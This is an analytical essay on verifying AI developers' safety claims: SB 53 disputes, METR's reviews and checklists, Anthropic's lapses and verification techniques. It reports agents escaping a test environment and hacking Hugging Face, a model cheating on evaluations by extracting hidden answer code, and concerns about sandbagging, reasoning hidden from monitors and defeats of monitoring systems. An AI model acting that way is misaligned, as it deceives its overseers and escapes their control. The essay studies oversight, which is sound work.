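The first public dispute under SB 53 was about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A few days after the release, The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had not implemented all the safeguards its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the safeguards in question as protections against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

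OpenAI replied that it had to add these only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Its spokesperson said the model had "completed our full testing and governance process" and had not shown long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's claim in that reply that it followed its process does little to settle the matter, since it could have completed the whole process under a mistaken reading of the rules. Its defense depends on whether it read the rules correctly and on its claim about the model's autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test of autonomy, so it used substitute tests and the judgment of its own staff. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks without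 help. That doesn't prove long-range autonomy, but it is a good reason to want stronger evidence than substitute tests.

The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's reply. A developer that interprets an ambiguous rule in the same report as the result has had the chance to choose the interpretation that lets the model pass. OpenAI's interpretation would have been much more convincing if the company had published it before testing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the framework ambiguous.

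California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026. The absence of public action is weak evidence about who was right, because an investigation could be secret and officials may have had more urgent cases.

One of those cases concerns a more serious failure in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs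 of the escape, and says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If OpenAI's account is right, the people who vouched for constant oversight may have believed what they said, like the head of safety who didn't know about the crashed run.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety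 Failures*). No court has ruled on the claims.

Meta's second-place entry on the LMArena leaderboard in April 2025 was a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released. Because the released model could be downloaded, LMArena was able to enter it too, and within about a week it had ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed the policy. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained its models on test questions.

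An attestation that Meta had followed the leaderboard's written rules could still have been true. SB 53 would not have helped either, because its ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, not how pleasant a model is to talk to. The gap between the tested and released models came to light because people could run the released one. Outsiders can run any public model, but they usually can't run the version without trained refusals, which matters most in tests of dangerous skills.

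### Anthropic's admitted lapses

In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and publicly reported four lapses.

- It completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better, without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
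- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to leave the margin of safety that the policy called for, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which Anthropic said had allowed better testing. The missing techniques are more worrying because they affect the result claim. A model that has to answer immediately, in a single attempt, may score well below its real ability. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but published no comparison that would let readers check this.

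The company responded to three of the four lapses partly by changing its policy. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the rule on updating tasks, and acknowledged that its methods couldn't give confident predictions about the margin. These changes may all be improvements, since a rule that nobody can follow offers no protection, but they also made it easier for the company to claim compliance the following year.

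Anthropic changed the policy again in May 2025, narrowing its stricter security standard, ASL-3, to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed that standard, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A statement that Opus 4 met the standard could be true under the new wording but false under the old.

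Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, and he describes the new policy's basic design principle as flexibility. By July the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fifth version that year. Anthropic lists the changes publicly and provides a marked-up comparison with the previous text for most versions, so readers can work out which rules applied on a given day. But someone who sees only that a model complied with the policy cannot tell how demanding the policy was.

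### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary promises they had made since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

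Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, so these figures don't mean that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. A company with excellent security would get no credit if it published nothing about it, and another could score well by describing measures it never carried out. The study is good evidence of how little a reader could confirm, but much weaker evidence of how often companies broke their promises.

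*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the content of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in other industries, and gave scores between 8 and 35 percent. The criteria are demanding, and a young industry might reasonably need time to meet them. But if the scores are even roughly fair, compliance with one of these frameworks is weak evidence that a developer has its risks under control.

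The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments consistently give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations and doesn't report how many commitments companies kept, so its cases, like collections of false certificates, don't show how common failures are. Nobody has published deficiency rates for system cards like those the PCAOB publishes for audits. The White House Accord of September 2026, under which six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, might eventually produce such figures.

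### Whether admissions make a developer more credible

Anthropic's list of lapses could count for or against its other statements. One point in their favor is that a developer can publish lapses only if it has looked for them. Inspectors find deficient audits even at the Big Four accounting firms, which have decades of practice. AI developers work under newer rules and tighter schedules, so one that never reports a lapse has probably not searched very hard. The admission about missing techniques also went against Anthropic's interest, because it cast doubt on low scores the company would have liked readers to accept.

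Sceptics can answer that Anthropic chose what to admit. It conducted the review, decided what counted as a lapse and judged the consequences, and every lapse it listed was minor. A company that wanted to look honest without disclosing much would publish a similar list. The lapses are also direct evidence that its procedures sometimes failed.

How much a developer's admission of a lapse should raise confidence in its other claims depends mainly on whether careless developers make admissions too. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and that 90 percent of their claims to have followed a procedure are true, compared with 70 percent for the rest. A reader who can't tell them apart should be 80 percent confident in such a claim. If careful developers admit a lapse in 60 percent of years and careless ones in 10 percent, an admission raises the reader's confidence in the developer's other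 claims to 87 percent, and a year without one lowers it to 76 percent. If careless developers learn to admit trivial lapses every other year, an admission raises confidence only to 81 percent.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied American companies that voluntarily reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to policing themselves. These companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that their admissions reflected genuine effort. But government inspectors could still visit their plants, so a company that reported small violations while hiding large ones took a risk. An AI developer that reported small departures from its evaluation protocol while hiding large ones would currently run much less risk.

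Admissions have also become riskier. Anthropic faced no consequences for its late evaluation in 2024, but a large developer that disclosed missing a deadline in its own framework today would be admitting to a possible violation of SB 53. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state put the figure in its complaint. An admission made despite such risks is stronger evidence of honesty than one made without them, but company lawyers will probably allow fewer admissions. SB 53 bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, and its penalty section contains no reduction for self-reporting. A reduction would make each admission weaker evidence of honesty, but readers would probably learn about more of the lapses.

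## Outside reviewers who rely on AI developers' answers

Outside reviewers can ask a developer about things its system card leaves out, but they often have to take the answers on trust. The best documented example is METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting outside human control. Companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for other research, but it takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It therefore has less reason than a commercial certifier to flatter the companies it examines, but it can't see much of their work unless they cooperate.

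METR tests a model mainly by giving it software tasks. It uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate will be too low if the model deliberately performs badly (sandbagging), or if the developer knows how to make the model perform better and hasn't told METR. METR can look for signs of both, but only the developer knows how it trained the model.

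### The assurance checklist

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that it asks a developer to confirm in writing. The answers serve the same purpose as the written representations that auditors collect from a company's managers. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Readers could not judge how large that increase should be, because METR's public report omitted the specific wording and some details of the checklist. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment and wrote that none of them affected the conclusions.

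METR published more in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is a condensed version of the table in which METR listed its assumptions next to OpenAI's assertions.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make METR's results misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
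| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag or tamper | The abilities METR measured fit the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts METR's core results, and OpenAI has shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically |
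| The model has no unexpectedly easy chances to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight |
| METR's assumptions behind a forecast upper limit of 20 hours are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR stated that it had not independently verified these assertions and that it assumed they were true.

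Some of the assertions are narrower than the assumptions beside them. METR needed to assume that training gave the model no incentive to hide things, but OpenAI ruled out only direct pressure. A model might learn to hide things indirectly, for instance if its developer penalizes only the cheating it detects. The assertion in the third row covers only known evidence, so it would be true even if nobody at OpenAI had looked for any. The last row contains no assertion that the public can assess. METR received more detail than it published, which may have closed some of these gaps, but it considered the published summary accurate.

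Phrases such as "no known evidence" resemble the wording of limited assurance, in which an auditor reports that nothing has come to its attention. An auditor must do some checking before using that wording, but a developer could answer the checklist without doing any.

METR's own tests supported some of the assumptions. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was in line with the trend. METR also ran the model inside OpenAI's Codex software to see if that brought out more ability, but the model seemed to do worse. METR read samples of the model's reasoning and found no evidence of sandbagging, although it called its evidence on this point weak. These checks make it less likely that the model was much more capable than it appeared. They could not show whether OpenAI's staff were letting the model do security-critical work unsupervised,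 so METR had to rely solely on what the company told it about that.

### An answer that Anthropic changed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a full checklist without the answers. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models might take on their own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. On August 20, 2025, Anthropic began sharing drafts and internal evidence with METR for a formal review.

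The checklist contained ten main assumptions. Several concerned METR's access, such as whether it could get the model to perform about as well as the best Anthropic had seen internally. Another was that no version of the model had tried to mislead its evaluators at any point in training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected such behavior. Confirming this demands more than saying that Anthropic knew of no sandbagging, which a developer could truthfully say without ever having looked. In a catch-all item, Anthropic was asked to confirm that it had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be.

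If each of ten answers had a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were right would be only about 60 percent. Some errors would barely weaken METR's conclusion, but the low overall chance is a reason to check the answers that matter most.

METR first tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them and so could not just repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal messaging system for volunteers who knew the subject, and it let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review on October 28, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

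One interview is a weak check. If an answer was wrong and a quarter of the relevant staff knew it, interviewing one randomly chosen member of that staff would miss the error 75 percent of the time, while interviewing ten would miss it about 6 percent of the time. METR also asked Anthropic to make the answers available to its employees so that anyone who spotted an error could report it. That may well be a better way to find a mistake that only a few people know about, but it leaves fewer people who haven't seen the answers to interview.

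The error that did come to light concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Developers and outside reviewers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts while behaving just as badly. METR therefore wanted to know how much such pressure Opus 4 had been under.

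Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. METR asked for details on this and four other points. Anthropic then investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR concluded that Opus 4 could in theory have misaligned goals that would not show in its written reasoning. This slightly reduced METR's confidence, but METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

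The first answer looks like an honest mistake, since a company that meant to deceive METR would be unlikely to have searched for evidence against itself and handed it over. Whoever wrote "negligible" probably believed it, just as the head of safety believed that all five runs had finished. An interview could easily have missed this error, because an employee who shared the belief would have confirmed it. Asking for details exposed the error because someone at Anthropic then had to check.

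One correction from five follow-ups is a high rate, but METR chose points it thought important, so the rate may not hold for the rest of the checklist. The other four follow-ups did not verify Anthropic's answers. METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Its only evidence on whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report was Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach of company policy. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

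Anthropic later described, in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with pressure on the reasoning of three models, including Opus 4. The problem went beyond those models, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses, has a section on chains of thought exposed to pressure from grading. A developer's answer about how it trained one model is therefore poor evidence about the next, so a reviewer has to ask again about each model.

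### Who can block or redact a review

METR signs nondisclosure agreements to see confidential material. These agreements usually give the developer some control over what METR can publish, and their terms have varied widely.

| METR's publication | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Review of Anthropic's report on automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic could veto it, but METR could say publicly that a review was under way |
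| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but could not block the report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it and could block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

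METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company would check the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But METR noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions about risk, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

A developer's right to remove findings can make a favorable review less informative. As a rough example, suppose a reviewer would raise a serious concern about 10 percent of safe developers and 60 percent of unsafe ones. A review with no concerns then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in favor of safety, and a reader who started at even odds should be 69 percent confident that the developer is safe. If developers secretly removed half of the concerns, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 and the reader's confidence to 58 percent. There is no sign that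 OpenAI removed any such concerns, but a reader of one evaluation has to rely on METR to know that.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also relied unusually heavily on information from OpenAI, because METR's own measurement failed. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals by using the long-term trend in AI abilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had also updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire.

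OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misbehavior. The following month, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs of the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. This suggests that a list of the incidents a company caught reveals little about how many it missed, though it does not directly refute METR's inference about monitoring of ordinary internal use, because the escape began in a testing environment. METR had warned that a reviewer would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

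The questionnaire came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a more ambitious exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

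The companies could still shape the report by redacting or anonymizing facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details disappeared without notice. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such decisions. Few commercial auditors would publish such an admission, and it helps readers judge which way any bias is likely to run.

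Each company could also leave the exercise without explanation until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Anthropic's veto over the May 2026 review may have done less to hide bad news than this right to leave silently, though the veto looks like the greater power. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

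### The evidence behind Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

In its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk, and METR reviewed several of the reports with access to material that the public could not see. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion about the risk because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

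In May, METR was more critical of a separate part of Anthropic's February risk report. That part argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, using AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It summarized the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

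The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 people did not at first choose the answer implying the lowest risk. It had followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* adds three facts that METR learned from its access to the questions and to a summary of the follow-ups.

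- One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted that person as saying no.
- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- The heading above the question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The missing answer is the clearest error, but a bigger problem is that one answer covered such a wide range of probabilities. An employee who thought there was a 45 percent chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was a 1 percent chance, so fifteen such ticks cannot support a claim that the risk is very low. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could also have biased the result, since nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic's staff had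 put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion without other evidence. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of science. That agreement is more informative than a second endorsement based on Anthropic's survey would have been, because it rests on evidence that did not come from Anthropic. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, and published reviews of both the original and the expected revision, so the mistake remained on the public record.

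#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

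Most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" as a clear no, but the private version was closer to "about two, and possibly more", and only someone who read both could have noticed the difference. Anthropic can fairly say that an estimate below two does not reach a factor of 2, and that it had a reason to err on the low side.

METR published that finding on November 5 alongside a much deeper study of its own. Over about 11 weeks, it examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing use, records of improvements in training methods and much else, and held about 15 interviews with key staff, compared with one in the 2025 review. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have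 been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

The study also shows how much a conclusion can depend on access. METR changed its view of what might slow further progress several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in its final view. A reviewer with less time or fewer documents might have stopped at one of the earlier views. Anthropic still withheld a few items as too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

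METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

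The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could add to the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions force readers to treat METR's conclusion as another attestation. It is a fairly strong one, since METR saw the evidence, took no fee and reached a conclusion awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public. Its main weakness is that, by METR's own account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who might have argued for a different one cannot see that evidence.

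The assessment seems to have had some effect, though the timing may be a coincidence. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR has also tested some safeguards directly. Its *Updates* list two exercises in 2026 in which METR staff spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. The first was at Anthropic in the spring, and the second was at OpenAI in the autumn, with a colleague from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. Before the tests, either company could honestly have confirmed on a checklist that it monitored its agents and knew of no such weaknesses.

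### How far different reviews rely on the company

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies, which differ partly in how far the auditor relies on the company's statements. An auditor at the first level mostly accepts them, while one at the second can compare them with interviews and more internal information. Audits at the third and fourth levels, which are not yet feasible, are meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. At the fourth level, the auditor would verify the company's claims continuously.

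The levels describe whole audits, and METR's projects have mostly been narrower, but in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation METR treated OpenAI's assertions much as a first-level auditor would. The November 2026 study of Anthropic was closer to the second level, because METR could check what people told it against internal data. It was not a third-level audit, because Anthropic decided which sensitive items to withhold, and a company trying to deceive METR would have withheld the ones that mattered.

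METR mostly asks whether a model is dangerous and whether the developer's argument holds up. It does not systematically check whether the developer did what its safety framework required, and these levels do not fill that gap by themselves. For the biology test, a reviewer like METR would ask whether a score of 41 percent supports the claim that the model lacks the dangerous skill. Somebody else would have to establish that the team completed five runs and graded them blind.

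Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine how an outside party could check whether an AI company follows its safety framework. They think such reviews could make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are cost, a risk of leaks and possible damage to the company's reputation. They suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each of six questions: who should do the review, what information the reviewer should consider, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect decisions about a model, and when to do the review.

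A company could therefore be comprehensive on one question and minimalist on another, and the second choice could undo much of the first. Even a highly qualified reviewer who sees only documents the company selected has the same limit as any other certifier in that position. A reviewer with full access to the logs does the public little good if the company keeps the findings secret. For evidence about procedure, what the reviewer sees probably matters most, followed by what the reviewer may disclose. Timing also matters. A review before release can delay a dangerous model. A yearly review would find the crashed run after people had been using the model for months, but it could cover many tests and so show how often the company departs from its protocols.

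Developers revise their frameworks often, so a reviewer would also need to establish which version applies before starting. Otherwise, the company could change a rule it had broken.

### The White House Accord

The largest AI companies have promised outside audits. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

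The order of those dates is a problem, because auditors are supposed to judge the criteria before they accept the work. An auditor hired in December will not know the minimum standards for another month, unless it sees drafts. Until then, it could audit a company against the company's own safety framework, but the company would then have both written the rules and chosen the auditor.

A promise to hire an auditor is also much weaker than a promise to complete an audit, let alone pass one. It does not specify whether the auditor will examine particular tests or only the controls around them. Audits of internal controls alone would be as weak as SOC 2 reports as evidence about a particular test. The promise also leaves open who counts as an outside auditor, what the auditor may see, what level of assurance it must give, and whether its conclusions will be made public. The companies will apparently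 do the hiring, and unless another rule prevents it, they could replace an auditor whose findings they dislike.

The Accord could still lead to better evidence than developers' answers to a checklist. Six companies would have auditors at about the same time, and a government that got them to sign could ask them to accept common terms, such as a ban on silent withdrawal and a duty to disclose redactions. METR has already obtained some of these terms from individual companies. A useful first question for each company in January would be what its auditor may publish without permission.

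The auditors are unlikely to produce much before the spring. METR took about 11 weeks to study one question at one company, with help from two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject well. At that pace, an auditor hired on December 31 would finish its first question in mid-March.

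## Records that can be checked without trusting the signer

A reviewer needs a developer's word only for what it cannot check itself. The simplest way to check a reported test is to rerun some of it. Suppose that a developer misreported a tenth of its results, and a certifier reruns k of them, chosen at random. The chance that the k include at least one misreported result is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^k,

which reaches about 90 percent at k = 22. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, uses the same formula to decide how much of a model's computation to check. The certifier needs about 22 reruns whether the developer reported 400 results or 40,000, but it would need 230 if only one result in a hundred were false. In the biology example, 22 random reruns of the 400 answers would include at least one of the 50 old ones from the crashed run about 95 percent of the time.

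Rerunning a sample of results works only if someone other than the developer draws the sample, after the developer can no longer change its records. A developer that knew the sample earlier could correct just those results, and one that drew the sample itself could keep drawing until it got one with no false results. If it had misreported a tenth of its results and privately drew 20 samples of 22, it would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one such sample. Software can redraw a sample almost instantly, so Song allows for a cheating provider that tries 2^64 draws. If the provider faked half its work, keeping the risk of missing it near one in a trillion then takes 105 checks in each of three groups. About 40 would be enough if the provider could draw only once.

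A record can be true even if a rerun gives a different answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and different chips round numbers differently. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with each answer. The verifier recomputes those values and allows for small differences caused by rounding. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, without false alarms. If the old answers in the crashed run came from an earlier version of the model, their fingerprints would not match the release candidate. But the verifier needs the model's weights and the full text of each exchange, which few developers give to outsiders.

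### Commitments published in advance

A developer can make later changes to its records detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that holds them. Changing one character changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash also doesn't reveal the file's contents, as long as they are hard to guess. A file that says only "five runs" is easy to guess, so the developer should add a long random string to it before computing the hash.

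For the biology test, the developer would write one file containing the protocol, the 80 questions, the number of runs, and a hash of the release candidate's weights. It would publish the file's hash before the first run and give the file to the certifier afterwards. If the certifier computes the same hash, the developer must have settled on that text by the publication date, so it could not have raised the 50 percent threshold after seeing a score of 55.

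Committing to a protocol does not prove that the developer followed it. A developer could also publish hashes of ten protocols and later reveal only the one that suits the result. A public register with a numbered entry for each test would make this harder, because readers could ask about entries whose protocols the developer never revealed.

The developer can also hash the logs as the test proceeds and have an outside witness keep copies of the hashes, so that it can't alter the logs later without someone noticing. However, a hash is just as valid for part of a file as for the whole. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a verification company that recorded pages at 3,413 public addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of them because it might have hashed only part of what was there. In most of these cases, its software had stopped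 reading at a fixed size. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it leaves out. Under this rule, a log of the biology test would have to show that one run stopped after 30 questions.

Commitments cannot detect records that were false from the start. If the team made up three runs and hashed them promptly, the records would still match their hashes in every later comparison.

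### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a record of what it ran, so the team running a test can't simply write down a run that never happened. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a version for AI safety tests in *Attestable Audits*.

1. A server starts an enclave, a protected area of the processor whose contents the server's owner cannot read or change. The enclave loads a program whose source code is public.
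2. The chip measures the program by hashing it. It signs the measurement, together with a fresh encryption key from the enclave, using a secret key that only the manufacturer's hardware holds.
3. The developer and the certifier check the signature and compare the measurement with the published reference. The developer then sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the certifier does the same with the questions and the test code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
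4. The enclave hashes the weights, code and questions, runs the test and computes the score.
5. The chip signs a statement linking those hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) says an outsider must verify that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the measurement matches a reference the outsider trusts, and that the statement is fresh. To establish freshness, the outsider supplies a random number that the chip must include in the statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

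In a biology test run this way, the team could not have invented three runs or filled a gap with old answers. But biologists grade the answers outside the enclave. The chip could sign a hash of the file meant for the graders, which would show that the file contained no names, but not that the grading was blind. Alternatively, a model could grade the answers inside the enclave, and the chip could record which scoring rules it used. Bicakci proposes this for grant applications, but points out that the attestation would still not show that the grading was fair or scientifically correct.

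Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to save memory. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the processor without an enclave to the graphics chip. The compressed model also scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the full model on the graphics chip, so a score signed in the enclave may understate what the full model can do.

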